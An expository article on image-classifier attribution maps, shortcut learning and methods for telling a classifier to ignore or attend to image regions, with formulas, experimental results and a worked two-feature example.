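# Asking an Image Classifier to Attend to a Region It Neglects

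## Attribution maps and corrections to them

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures, for example as "horse" or "bus". Most are neural networks with millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a classifier chose a label. Researchers therefore compute attribution maps, which score each part of an image by how much it contributed to the classifier's output, according to some method. People who inspect these maps sometimes find that the classifier chose the right label based on the wrong part of the image. Since the late 2010s, researchers have developed ways for people to correct the classifier by marking regions. Usually, people mark a region that the classifier should stop using. Asking the classifier to use a region that the map shows as unimportant is rarer and harder to define.

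In a well-known example, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, trained a standard network, VGG-16, on 1,470 photographs from the public PASCAL VOC 2007 collection, in five classes: horse, cat, bird, bus and dog. Only horse photographs carried a source tag, a line of text in the lower left corner. The network labelled 78 per cent of the test images correctly, but on horse photographs its attribution map was bright over the tag and dark over the horse. A dark area like this is called a low-attribution region, because the map scores it as contributing little or nothing. A person looking at the map could object both that the network used the tag and that it did not use the horse.

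### How a map is computed

For each image, a classifier computes one score per class and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. It assigns the label of the class with the highest probability. An attribution method takes one of these numbers, usually the score $S_c$ for a class $c$, and estimates how much each part of the image affects it.

Input gradients attribute the class score $S_c$ to individual pixels. The method in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) takes the derivative of $S_c$ with respect to each pixel, so a pixel gets a high value if a tiny change to it would move the score a lot. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) note in *Right for the Right Reasons* that the gradients can be too small to be informative for an image far from the decision boundary, the line at which the label would flip.

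*Grad-CAM* (2016) works on coarser material, the small grids of numbers (feature maps) in the network's last convolutional layer, each of which responds to some learned pattern at each position in the image. It takes the gradient of $S_c$ with respect to every cell, averages the gradients over each grid $A^k$ to get one weight $\alpha_k$ per grid, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero:

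$$L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Grad-CAM produces a rough heatmap that software enlarges to the size of the image. Raw pixel gradients tend to be noisy, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes, and the deeper layer carries more information about the class. Because the last step discards negative totals, a region can be dark on the map either because it had no effect or because it counted against the class.

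Other methods remove parts of the input and measure how the output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered one portion of the image after another with a grey square. A sharp drop in the probability of the correct class meant that the classifier relied on the covered portion. LIME, a later method, switches many combinations of image segments on and off and fits a weighted sum to the resulting predictions. The weight $w_j$ of segment $j$ is its attribution.

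### Shortcuts

The source tag on the horse photographs is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where the classifier will be used. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes other examples. Classifiers that recognise cows on grass fail to recognise them at a beach. A network that detected pneumonia on X-rays did much worse on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions.

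The smallest example in "Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" shows why ordinary training does not rule out shortcuts. A simple network was trained to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. It did very well on new images with the same layout, but no better than chance when the shapes appeared in other positions. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all fit the training labels equally well, and a test set drawn from the same source cannot distinguish them either.

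Ross and colleagues built a version with a corner patch, Decoy MNIST, which later work on corrections has often reused. Each image shows a handwritten digit with a small grey square in a random corner. The shade of the square encodes the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. A network that reached 96 per cent accuracy on ordinary test digits fell to 55 per cent on Decoy MNIST.

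A classifier trained on data that contains a shortcut may or may not use it. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, found a source tag on about one-fifth of the horse images and tested its effect on two classifiers. One was a Fisher vector model, an older type that is not a deep network. Cutting out the tag weakened its "horse" prediction, and pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed its prediction from car to horse. The other, a deep network, relied on the horse and rider, and its output barely changed when the tag was removed. However, the VGG-16 network of Schramowski and colleagues did learn to use the tag. Someone therefore has to inspect each classifier, which is the main practical use of attribution maps here. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey,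 divides the field into detecting shortcuts and mitigating them. Correcting a map is an attempt to go directly from detection to mitigation.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

That attempt depends on the map's faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes what the model computes. Plausibility is how closely the map agrees with what a person considers important. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues that the two must be kept separate, since a map can have either without the other. The Fisher vector model's map highlighted the tag, which made it implausible as an account of horses, but the cutting and pasting confirmed that it was faithful to the model. If the map had highlighted the horse's body instead, it would have been plausible but unfaithful, and a user would have seen nothing to correct.

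Plausibility is the easier property to measure. A person outlines the object, and a program counts how many of the map's important pixels fall inside the outline. *EvalAttAI* (2023) describes several scores of this type and warns that a reasonable-looking map may misrepresent the features the model uses. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) applies such scores to a network that classifies people in photographs as male or female. Before any correction, 35 per cent of the pixels on the person counted as bright, against 31 per cent of those in the background, so by this measure the map barely separated the two. An overlap score cannot show whether the network neglects the person or the map describes the network badly.

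Testing faithfulness requires an experiment on the model, and there is still no agreed definition to test against. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that most treatments define faithfulness informally or through a specific test, and proposes two conditions. The scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone alters the input, and the alterations must be of a kind found in the model's training data. The paper is about language models, but the second condition is also relevant to the grey square. Most training photographs don't contain one, so part of the drop in probability may occur because the picture is unusual.

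An attribution map can leave out something the classifier does use, which is the worrying error for anyone who wants to point at a dark region. Ross and colleagues showed a clear case in tabular data rather than images. They joined the features of a flower dataset to those of a breast cancer dataset, so that either set could predict the label. Removing the flower features from the test data cut average accuracy from 92 to 81 per cent, so the network depended on them. But LIME marked only one feature as important, and it came from the cancer data. Input gradients did better in this case.

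Attribution methods also disagree on images. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the explanations of an uncorrected Decoy MNIST network fell on the misleading square. The result was 23 per cent with input gradients, 39 with Grad-CAM and 60 with LIME. Part of the spread may reflect how each method distributes its scores. Even so, low attribution is primarily a property of the map, and a person who asks a classifier to attend to a region that is dark on the map may be asking for something it already does.

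### The cycle of explanatory interactive learning

In explanatory interactive learning, the model explains its prediction, a person corrects the explanation, and the training procedure updates the model on the correction. The framework comes from Teso and Kersting's *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) and their later conference paper, *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (2019). It starts with a classifier trained on a few labelled images and a large pool of unlabelled ones. The system picks an image from the pool, typically one on which the classifier is uncertain, and shows it to a person with the predicted label and an explanation of that label. The person returns the true label and, where necessary, a correction to the explanation. The system adds both to the training data, retrains the classifier and picks another image, until it reaches the limit on questions or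 the classifier is good enough. Friedrich and colleagues call the four steps Select, Explain, Obtain and Revise.

Teso and Kersting distinguish three cases. If the classifier is right for the right reasons, its label and explanation are both correct and the person does nothing. If it is wrong for the wrong reasons, the person corrects only the label, although Teso and Kersting argue that the explanation must be wrong too. If it is right for the wrong reasons, as with the horse and the tag, the person corrects the explanation. Schramowski and colleagues kept this arrangement two years later and suggested feedback on the explanations of wrong predictions as future work.

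Two things about this scheme matter for regions that a classifier neglects. One is the silence about wrong predictions. A classifier may well go wrong because it ignored the part of the image that would have settled the matter, and a corrected label does not tell it where that part is. (Nor is it obvious that the explanation of a wrong label must itself be wrong: a network could rely on the horse's body and still answer "cow".) The other is the form of the correction. Teso and Kersting allow that a correction could concern relevance, direction of influence or relative importance, but the one they collect in their experiments is

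$$C = \{\, j : |w_j| > 0 \ \text{and the user believes component } j \text{ is irrelevant} \,\}$$

where $w_j$ is the LIME weight of component $j$. A component enters $C$ only if its weight, positive or negative, differs from zero. The tag qualifies. A horse with zero weight cannot, whatever the person thinks of it, so the complaint that the classifier left the horse out has no way into the system.

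People evidently do meet explanations that both include something irrelevant and omit something relevant. Schramowski and colleagues showed 106 participants a simulated learner that classified images of three by three pixels. The true rule was that both top corners are white. In one condition the explanations settled on the two top right pixels, which included an irrelevant pixel and left out the top left corner. Participants did not forgive wrong explanations even when the predictions were correct.

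### Three questions about a type of feedback

A designer who adds a new kind of correction to this cycle has to decide what the correction means, how to obtain it from a person, and how it changes the model. These questions are separate because answering one does not settle the others. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar division for agents that learn from rewards, with human-centred, interface-centred and model-centred dimensions of feedback.

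A mask is a grid of ones and zeros, the size of the image, that records which pixels a person marked but not what the network should do with them. In the main experiment of Schramowski and colleagues, a plant physiologist reviewed a network that detects disease on sugar beet leaves and decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. She masked the whole leaf tissue, and training only penalised reliance on pixels outside the mask. Satriani and colleagues likewise treated every pixel outside the person as irrelevant. Such a penalty does not require the network to use anything in particular inside the mask, even though the mask may look like a request to use that region. That request is a separate instruction, and it can mean several things. *Talking Back* (Dix, Turchi and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is true even for a single number such as age, where a person may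 say that age must be used, that a high age counts, or that the threshold is 18.

How the message is obtained also affects what we can conclude from an experiment. The physiologist's expert judgement was applied to the whole dataset through masks. Satriani and colleagues used existing outlines of people from a public image collection instead of asking users. Such outlines are complete and precise, so results obtained with them are weak evidence of how well a method would work with a hurried person's marks.

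To change the model, a designer can add a term to the training objective, add altered images to the training data, or intervene in a single prediction. Only one of the two complaints about the horse photograph gives the training procedure a definite target. If the tag should not matter, its attribution should go to zero. Ross and colleagues considered the reverse, forcing input gradients to be large in relevant areas, but decided against it because those gradients should often be small far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

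Of the six methods Friedrich and colleagues compared, four penalise wrong explanations, one adds altered training images, and only one, Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT), rewards right explanations. Another possible reason for this imbalance, which they offer as an intuition, is that people find it harder to know the right reason than the wrong one, because the relevant part of an image is usually much smaller than the rest. This argument is weak for horses, which anybody can point to, and much stronger for leaves in an early stage of infection, where even an expert may be unsure what a valid explanation looks like.

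A rejection marks a region the classifier used and should ignore, while a request to attend, which some papers call missing-region feedback, marks a low-attribution region the classifier should use. A person could reasonably send both for the horse photograph, since neither replaces the other. If the classifier stops using the tag, it may rely on wooden hurdles instead of the horse; Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the Fisher vector model also used hurdles to classify images as "horse". If it starts using the horse, it may still use the tag as well.

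## Telling a classifier to ignore a region

A person who rejects the source tag on a horse photograph wants the classifier's output to stay the same whatever appears in that corner. This property is invariance. Write $x$ for the image, $f(x)$ for the output and $m$ for the mask, with ones on the rejected pixels. The classifier is invariant to the rejected region if

$$f(x) = f(x') \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ that differs from } x \text{ only where } m = 1$$

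*Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals* (Zhang, Williams and Toni, 2024) uses a narrower definition for shortcuts that an experimenter has added to the images. Under it, the output must not change when the experimenter swaps one class's tag for another's. This is easy to test because the experimenter controls the tags.

If changing a pixel never changes the output, the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel is zero, so training can aim for a zero derivative. But a zero derivative at one photograph means only that tiny changes to the tag have no effect there, and removing the tag could still change the prediction.

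### A penalty on gradients

Ross and colleagues turned the zero target into an explanation loss, a term in the training objective that penalises attribution maps which disagree with a person's mask. Their full objective is

$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} + \underbrace{\lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d} \Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} + \underbrace{\lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2}_{\text{regularisation}}$$

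The "right answers" term is the usual loss for classifiers. $y_{nk}$ is 1 if image $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability, so the term grows as the predicted probability of the true class falls. The regularisation term sums the squares of the network's learned numbers $\theta_i$, which discourages extreme values.

The "right reasons" term is the explanation loss. $A_{nd}$ is 1 if a person marked pixel $d$ of image $n$ as irrelevant. The derivative measures how much a small change in that pixel would change the sum of the log probabilities over the classes, and squaring it penalizes increases and decreases equally. Where $A_{nd}$ is 0, the product is 0 whatever the gradient, so the network can use or ignore an unmarked pixel without penalty. Ross and colleagues preferred a penalty to deleting the marked pixels because even an expert's marks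 may be imprecise.

$\lambda_1$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers usually choose such settings by accuracy on held-out images, but that doesn't help if those images contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the "right answers" and "right reasons" terms are about equal in size. Values ten times larger or smaller than that made little difference. At much larger values, the penalty outweighed the labels and the network's predictions were no better than chance.

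Ross and colleagues marked the grey square in every Decoy MNIST training image. Test accuracy rose from 55 per cent to match the 96 per cent the network reached on ordinary digits, though they show this recovery only in a chart, without an exact figure. Ghitu, Piratla and Wicker (2025) repeated the experiment with their own networks in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* and reported a rise in average accuracy from 64 to 92 per cent. The joined flower and cancer data allowed a harsher test because Ross and colleagues could remove the flower features altogether. After they penalised those features in training, accuracy was almost exactly the same whether or not the features were present.

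### Altered copies of the image

A designer can also teach a classifier by example to ignore a region. CAIPI, Teso and Kersting's algorithm for explanatory interactive learning, makes $c$ new training images for each rejected component. Each is a copy of the original with the same label, but with the rejected component replaced by random values, an alternative value, or the same component from another training image of that class. For example, a horse photograph with noise in place of the source tag is still labeled "horse". Borrowing from another horse photograph would do little against a source tag, because that photograph would often have a tag too. CAIPI changes only the training data, so it works with any type of classifier.

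Teso and Kersting explain the effect with a linear classifier, which scores an image by a weighted sum of its features, $\langle w, \phi(x)\rangle$. Suppose that two altered copies $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_2$ both just reach the minimum score that training demands for their label. Their scores are then equal, so

$$\langle w,\ \phi(\bar x_1) - \phi(\bar x_2)\rangle = 0$$

The copies differ only in the rejected component, so the weights must keep that difference from affecting the score. With enough varied copies, the score's sensitivity to that component approaches zero, which is the result the gradient penalty is designed to produce directly.

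They compared the two methods on a decoy version of Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothing and accessories in ten classes. A network without correction labelled 48 per cent of the test images correctly. CAIPI raised this to 82 per cent with one altered copy per training image, and the gradient penalty raised it to 85 per cent. With more copies, CAIPI overtook the penalty. A program supplied the corrections and marked every misleading pixel and nothing else, so these are results for ideal feedback. They also slightly favour CAIPI, because its copies contained squares of random shade, just as the test images did, and a person who rejects a region in a photograph seldom knows what will appear there later.

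### Rejection as evidence

The masks for Decoy MNIST existed before training. In *Correcting Classification*, Bekkemoen and Langseth (2021) instead collect masks after the network has trained. They show an annotator its attribution maps for some of the training images, and the annotator can accept a map or reject regions of it. The program records the answer as a mask $F$, with 1 for each irrelevant pixel. Regions the annotator approved and regions they never considered both get 0, so the network can't learn anything from an acceptance.

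Their network is Bayesian, meaning that it holds a probability distribution over each of its weights instead of a single number. Training updates these distributions on evidence, which at the start consists of images and labels. A rejection becomes one more piece of evidence. The obvious candidate is the statement that the gradients on the rejected pixels are zero, but nobody knows how such gradients are distributed, so the network cannot compute how probable the statement is. Bekkemoen and Langseth therefore move the rejection to the last convolutional layer, whose values (activations) they can treat as normally distributed. They shrink $F$ to the size of that layer's grids, select the activations $a_F$ that lie under rejected pixels and affect the prediction, and add $a_F = 0$ to the evidence. With $a_{F^c}$ for all other activations, the fit to one image $X$ with label $y$ becomes

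$$\log P(y \mid a_F = 0,\, a_{F^c}) + \log P(a_F = 0 \mid X,\, a_{F^c})$$

The left expression rewards the network for predicting the label with the rejected activations set to zero, and the right one rewards weights that would bring those activations to zero anyway. Both are log probabilities, and the method needs no separate penalty strength like $\lambda_1$.

Bekkemoen and Langseth tried this on a version of Decoy MNIST with squares in all four corners. Feedback on 189 training images, 0.4 per cent of the total, raised accuracy from 72.5 to 97.0 per cent, compared with 98.7 per cent for a network trained on images without the squares. On photographs of cats and dogs, which had no obvious shortcut, accuracy rose only from 88.6 to 89.4 per cent, even with feedback on 1,012 images.

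In the third dataset, of skin lesions, nearly half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones contained coloured patches, so a patch reliably indicated a benign lesion. After rejections on 292 images, balanced accuracy (the average over the two classes) on images without patches rose from 70.2 to 72.1 per cent. But the network detected 80 per cent of malignant lesions, down from 90 per cent. A clinic might prefer the uncorrected network, even though it relies more on the patches.

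Bekkemoen and Langseth list "richer feedback semantics" as future work and note that their framework only lets annotators reject regions. A rejection is expressed as the evidence $a_F = 0$, so an annotator who wanted the network to use a region would have to supply a nonzero value or a different kind of statement.

### Zero at more than one point

In a deep network the gradient can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person. A penalty that makes it zero at the training image may therefore achieve little a short distance away. Ghitu and colleagues replace the gradient at the image with the largest gradient anywhere near it:

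$$\lambda \max_{\|\xi\|<\epsilon} \big\| m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \big\|$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the change $\xi$ alters only rejected pixels, and only the gradients at those pixels matter. If the largest of these gradients is small, changing the rejected pixels by up to $\epsilon$ can change the output only slightly. This is much closer to what a person would mean by invariance.

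Finding the exact maximum is intractable for networks of realistic size, so Ghitu and colleagues offer three approximations. The first tries random changes and keeps the worst, and the second searches for the worst change step by step, but both can miss it. The third, the certified variant, calculates limits that the gradient is guaranteed not to exceed, but these limits become too loose to be useful in large networks such as ResNet-18.

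They report accuracy on the worst-served group of images in each dataset, which drops sharply when a network depends on a shortcut. These are their percentages for the four image collections on which they could run the certified variant:

| Dataset | No correction | 2017 loss | Certified variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 22 | 85 | 95 |
| Skin images with added squares | 48 | 68 | 78 |
| Skin lesions with coloured patches | 52 | 63 | 72 |
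| Plant images | 53 | 65 | 82 |

Some of these figures vary a lot between training runs. The standard deviation is 21 percentage points for the 2017 loss on plants, but the gain on Decoy MNIST varies much less.

The skin lesion results also show that a network can meet a zero target in an unwanted way, by becoming less sensitive to the region it should use. With the 2017 loss, accuracy on the worst group rose, but average accuracy fell from 82 to 73 per cent. Ghitu and colleagues measured how strongly the gradients could vary inside and outside the mask, and concluded that the network had become insensitive to both regions, so the penalty had suppressed much of the lesion along with the coloured patches.

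The experiment with damaged masks is probably the most useful one for people who draw masks. Masks that were too large did the most harm, because they also covered part of the object, while masks that were too small made little difference. Marking a rejected region tightly is therefore safer, even at the risk of missing its edges. With the certified variant, masks on a fifth of the training images were enough.

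Zhang and colleagues found a related weakness in deeper networks. They added text tags to 5,232 chest X-rays of children, "ABC" for healthy and "XYZ" for pneumonia, and trained three standard networks on them. The 2017 loss could remove a tag from the input gradients while the tag still produced strong activations in later layers. When they swapped the tags in the test images, one of the three, DenseNet-121, performed much worse despite the correction. The corrected networks also remained sensitive to tags on knee X-rays, where the tags encoded the grade of arthritis.

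Their own method penalises activations under the mask at several depths of the network. It performed about as well as training on images without tags, and swapping the tags made little difference. It also trained much faster, completing 11.8 steps per second on one network against 2.6 for the 2017 loss, which requires the gradient of a gradient.

To reduce the work of marking, Zhang and colleagues also trained a teacher network on a small set of clean images and turned its low-attribution regions into rejection masks. This worked for pneumonia even when the clean set was 1 per cent of the data, but much less reliably for knees. It is also risky, because if the teacher neglects a region that matters, the mask trains the next network to neglect it too.

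### The next shortcut

Telling a classifier to ignore a region doesn't specify what it should use instead, even if it becomes perfectly invariant to that region. Ross and colleagues demonstrated this with images of five by five pixels in four colours. In one class, the four corners all had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. A network could therefore classify every image by the corners alone or by the top row alone.

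Without feedback, the network learned the corner rule every time. When Ross and colleagues marked the corners as irrelevant, it switched to the top row, although the feedback gave no information about those pixels. This took marks on about 1,000 images, or only 50 if every training step included some of the marked images. With intermediate amounts of feedback, the network mixed the two rules. The top row was the only alternative that fitted the labels in this dataset, whereas a horse photograph offers several alternatives, including the hurdles.

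They used the same behaviour in a search procedure called "find another explanation", which needs no human marks. It starts with an ordinary network and records the pixels with the largest gradients in each training image, often those with at least 67 per cent of the maximum. It adds these pixels to a mask of rejected pixels and trains a new network, then adds that network's most important pixels to the mask and trains again. The procedure ends when accuracy drops or the gradient maps stop changing. An expert can then compare the networks and choose the one with the best explanation.

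On the coloured images, the procedure first produced a network that used the corner rule, then one that used the top-row rule, and then one that did no better than guessing. On Decoy MNIST, a single round restored normal accuracy, although nobody had pointed out the squares. In later rounds, some of the networks began to use the squares again, because the procedure had rejected first the squares and then parts of the digit, leaving little else to use.

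Which rule a classifier learns next also depends on the type of classifier. Teso and Kersting used the same images with support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that learns one weight per feature. A version that favours few non-zero weights tended towards the top-row rule from the start, because that rule involves fewer pixels, and CAIPI's altered copies could shift it towards either rule. The copies had little effect on a version without this preference, because it could keep some weight on both rules. Someone who rejects a region therefore cannot predict from the image alone what the classifier will use instead.

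Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge that suppressing some shortcuts can make a model rely more heavily on others, but argue that the fault lies mainly in the earlier step of finding the shortcuts. This is a fair defence of their loss function, though it helps less for a user who sees one map at a time and cannot mark a shortcut that the classifier has not yet started to use.

### Rejecting everything except the object

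The person could instead tell the classifier to ignore everything except the part that matters. When Ross and colleagues did this on the coloured images by marking every pixel except the corners, the network reached 95 per cent accuracy with fewer than 100 training images, compared with almost 10,000 without feedback. Marking only the corners lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough, possibly because the top-row rule is harder to learn. That rule allows 24 arrangements of three different colours, whereas the four corners can match in only four ways.

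Results on photographs are less encouraging. Bekkemoen and Langseth used outlines from a segmentation network to reject everything outside the animal in pictures of cats and dogs. They observed that their classifier then concentrated on the faces instead of the whole body. This may be a sensible way to tell cats from dogs, but the feedback did not favor the face over the rest of the body.

In a study of gender classification, Satriani and colleagues labelled 1,830 photographs, each showing one person, half male and half female, and rejected everything outside the person. Starting from the network EfficientNet-B0, they compared the 2017 loss, CAIPI with one, three or five altered copies per image, and a combination of the loss and CAIPI. In each round they selected five images, either ones the network was uncertain about or ones it had classified correctly with high confidence.

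With the 2017 loss, the network's map moved away from the background but not much towards the person. The share of background pixels that were bright on the map fell from 31 per cent to between 19 and 23 per cent, while the share of person pixels that were bright was 32 to 39 per cent, compared with 35 before. Accuracy fell from 74.6 per cent to between 68 and 72 per cent.

CAIPI had a stronger effect on the map. With five copies of each confidently classified image, 49 per cent of the person's pixels were bright and only 18 per cent of the background's, but accuracy fell to 66.1 per cent. Combining the methods, with one copy per image, produced nearly the same map at 73.3 per cent accuracy. CAIPI with one copy of each uncertain image had the highest accuracy, 75.4 per cent, but it classified at most about two more test images correctly than the uncorrected network did.

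Satriani and colleagues also hoped to make the errors fairer. Women accounted for 54 per cent of the uncorrected network's errors, and most of the corrected networks came closer to an even split. However, the two most even splits occurred in settings where only 22 and 23 per cent of the person's pixels were bright, well below the uncorrected network's share. If attention to the person made the classifier fairer, those settings should have been among the least fair.

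The outlines may be part of the reason. They include clothing, one of the stereotypical cues Satriani and colleagues want to address, so a network can follow the mask completely and still classify people by their clothes.

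## What "attend to this region" can mean

Ross and colleagues chose not to reward large gradients in relevant areas, and a logistic classifier with a single feature shows why. The classifier multiplies the feature $x$ by a weight $w$ and converts the product, the logit, into a probability $p$. The gradient of that probability is

$$\frac{dp}{dx} = w\,p(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.5$, the gradient is $0.25w$. At $p = 0.99$, it is only about $0.01w$, although the weight on the feature is the same. Training that rewarded large gradients would therefore favour less confident predictions on images the classifier already labels correctly.

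Measuring the gradient of the logit removes this problem here, because that gradient equals $w$ everywhere. The lack of a target is harder to fix, because nothing about a horse determines how large $w$ should be. Anyone designing a request to attend has to choose what counts as compliance, and a sensible choice depends on why the region was dark.

### Why a region can be dark on the map

The classifier may never have learned to use what the region contains, as happened with the top row in the coloured images of Ross and colleagues. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) explains a network's preference for one feature over another partly by availability, which is how easily a model can extract and use a feature. Networks sometimes rely on an available feature even when another predicts the label better. This bias is greater in nonlinear models than in linear ones, and depth amplifies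 it. A request to attend makes the most sense in this situation, because the region holds information that the classifier doesn't yet use.

The region may instead hold evidence that another region also supplies. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate this with a tiny network whose output amounts to

$$y = \min(1,\ i_1 + i_2)$$

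When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves $y$ at 1, and both gradients are zero. Gradients and single removals therefore score each input zero, although the two inputs together produce the whole output. DeepLIFT compares the input with a reference, such as all zeros, and divides the difference in output among the inputs, so both get credit.

Saturation can also occur without redundancy. If $y = \min(1, i_1)$ and $i_1 = 2$, the gradient is zero because the output is capped at 1, but removing the input lowers $y$ from 1 to 0. The input would therefore be dark in a gradient map but bright in a removal map.

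The map may also be wrong about the classifier. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods that are complete (the attributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output) and linear (the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their attributions). Integrated Gradients and SHAP, two popular methods, have both properties. The paper proves that when the class of models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. This doesn't show that every map fails, but having these properties doesn't guarantee that a method's maps are accurate.

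Finally, the person may be mistaken, and the region may contain nothing that helps predict the label. A network forced to use such a region can only memorise its training images or learn an accidental pattern in them.

A few direct tests can distinguish these cases better than re-examining the map. If the classifier gives the right answer with everything outside the region covered, it can already use the region. If it fails, a developer can train a second classifier on that region alone. Success on new images would suggest that the region contains the information but the original classifier never learned it. Bilodeau and colleagues favour this kind of approach, noting that repeated evaluations of the model can outperform complex attribution methods once the question is concrete.

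### Six readings

Let $R$ be the region a person marked, $y$ the correct label and $f_c(x)$ the classifier's score for class $c$. An attribution method gives each part $j$ of the image a value $a_j$, and $A_R$ is the sum of those values over $R$. A prime marks values after the correction. Three readings of "attend to this region" concern the map:

$$\text{larger attribution:}\quad \lvert A'_R\rvert > \lvert A_R\rvert$$

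$$\text{higher rank:}\quad \#\{Q : \lvert A'_Q\rvert > \lvert A'_R\rvert\} < \#\{Q : \lvert A_Q\rvert > \lvert A_R\rvert\}$$

$$\text{larger share:}\quad \frac{\lvert A'_R\rvert}{\sum_j \lvert a'_j\rvert} > \frac{\lvert A_R\rvert}{\sum_j \lvert a_j\rvert}$$

In the formula for rank, $Q$ stands for any other region, and the symbol # counts how many of them outrank $R$.

The other three concern what the classifier does when parts of the image disappear. Write $x_R$ for the image with everything outside $R$ covered, $x_{-R}$ for the image with only $R$ covered, and $x_\emptyset$ for an image that is covered completely:

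$$\text{sufficiency:}\quad \arg\max_c f_c(x_R) = y$$

$$\text{necessity:}\quad f_y(x_{-R}) < f_y(x)$$

$$\text{direction:}\quad f_c(x_R) > f_c(x_\emptyset)$$

Direction means that the region counts as evidence for a class $c$ that the person names. This class is usually the correct label but doesn't have to be, since a physician could point out a suspicious spot on a lesion that is benign overall.

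The map readings are easy to satisfy without any useful change. Multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by ten makes every attribution ten times larger and changes no label. This scaling doesn't change rank or share, but both can improve because other attributions shrink, even if the classifier uses the region no more than before. All three readings also depend on the map being faithful. *VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022), which presents a method for systems that answer questions about pictures, makes the same point about any attempt to align a model's explanation with a person's.

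Taking absolute values also discards the sign, which matters for direction. Shrikumar and colleagues keep positive and negative contributions separate for a related reason. If the two were combined, they could cancel, and a region with equally strong evidence for and against a class would look irrelevant.

Sufficiency and necessity don't require the map, but they do require choosing what to put in the covered area. Black pixels create edges that were not in the photograph, so some researchers use a blurred copy instead. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (Bharti, Yi and Sulam, 2024) averages the output over many fillings and includes an experiment that shows how much the filling matters. A network was trained to recognise smiles in photographs of celebrities, and the mouth alone was sufficient. When the mouth was covered and a generative model filled the gap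 realistically, it consistently produced another smile, to match the rest of the face. With this filling the mouth wasn't necessary by itself, although a grey rectangle might well have made it look so. The necessary region included the dimples and eyes as well as the mouth.

The two conditions also come in different strengths. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, look for a minimal set of pixels that still produces a classifier's original label when all other pixels are masked. Across three networks and three datasets, these sets covered about 4 per cent of the image on average. But the classifier can be much less confident in the label. For one such set, a ResNet-50 network still returned "washbasin", but with a confidence of 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole photograph. Kelly and Chockler therefore also define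 versions that require a minimum confidence. Matching the original confidence required about 53 per cent of the image on average.

A sufficient region can also stop being sufficient when more of the picture is shown. In one photograph, a small set of pixels was enough for the network to predict "ladybug", but revealing at most 20 more pixels changed the prediction to "adolescent newt". With the whole image visible, the prediction was "ladybug" again. Bharti and colleagues have a stricter condition, super sufficiency, which requires the prediction to stay close to the original both for the region alone and for every larger set of pixels containing it.

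Definitions of necessity vary in a similar way. The formula above only requires the score to fall. Kelly and Chockler require the label to change, and Bharti and colleagues require the prediction to return to roughly what the classifier outputs for an uninformative input. A person who says "use the horse" has probably not decided which of these they mean.

### Two features and four classifiers

A small example shows how much the readings can differ. A logistic classifier takes two inputs, a patch $x_1$ and an object $x_2$. In the training data, both equal $+1$ for class 1 and $-1$ for class 0, so the patch is a perfect shortcut. The logit is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the attribution of each feature is its weight times its value, and covering a feature sets it to 0. The table gives the classifier's probability of class 1 for a class 1 object under four choices of weights. In the last column, the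 patch is $-1$, its value for class 0 in training.

| Weights (patch, object) | Both visible | Object's share of attribution | Object alone | Patch alone | Patch flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0.5) | 0.99 | 11% | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| (6, −1.5) | 0.99 | 20% | 0.18 | >0.99 | <0.01 |
| (6, 3) | >0.99 | 33% | 0.95 | >0.99 | 0.05 |
| (0, 4.5) | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

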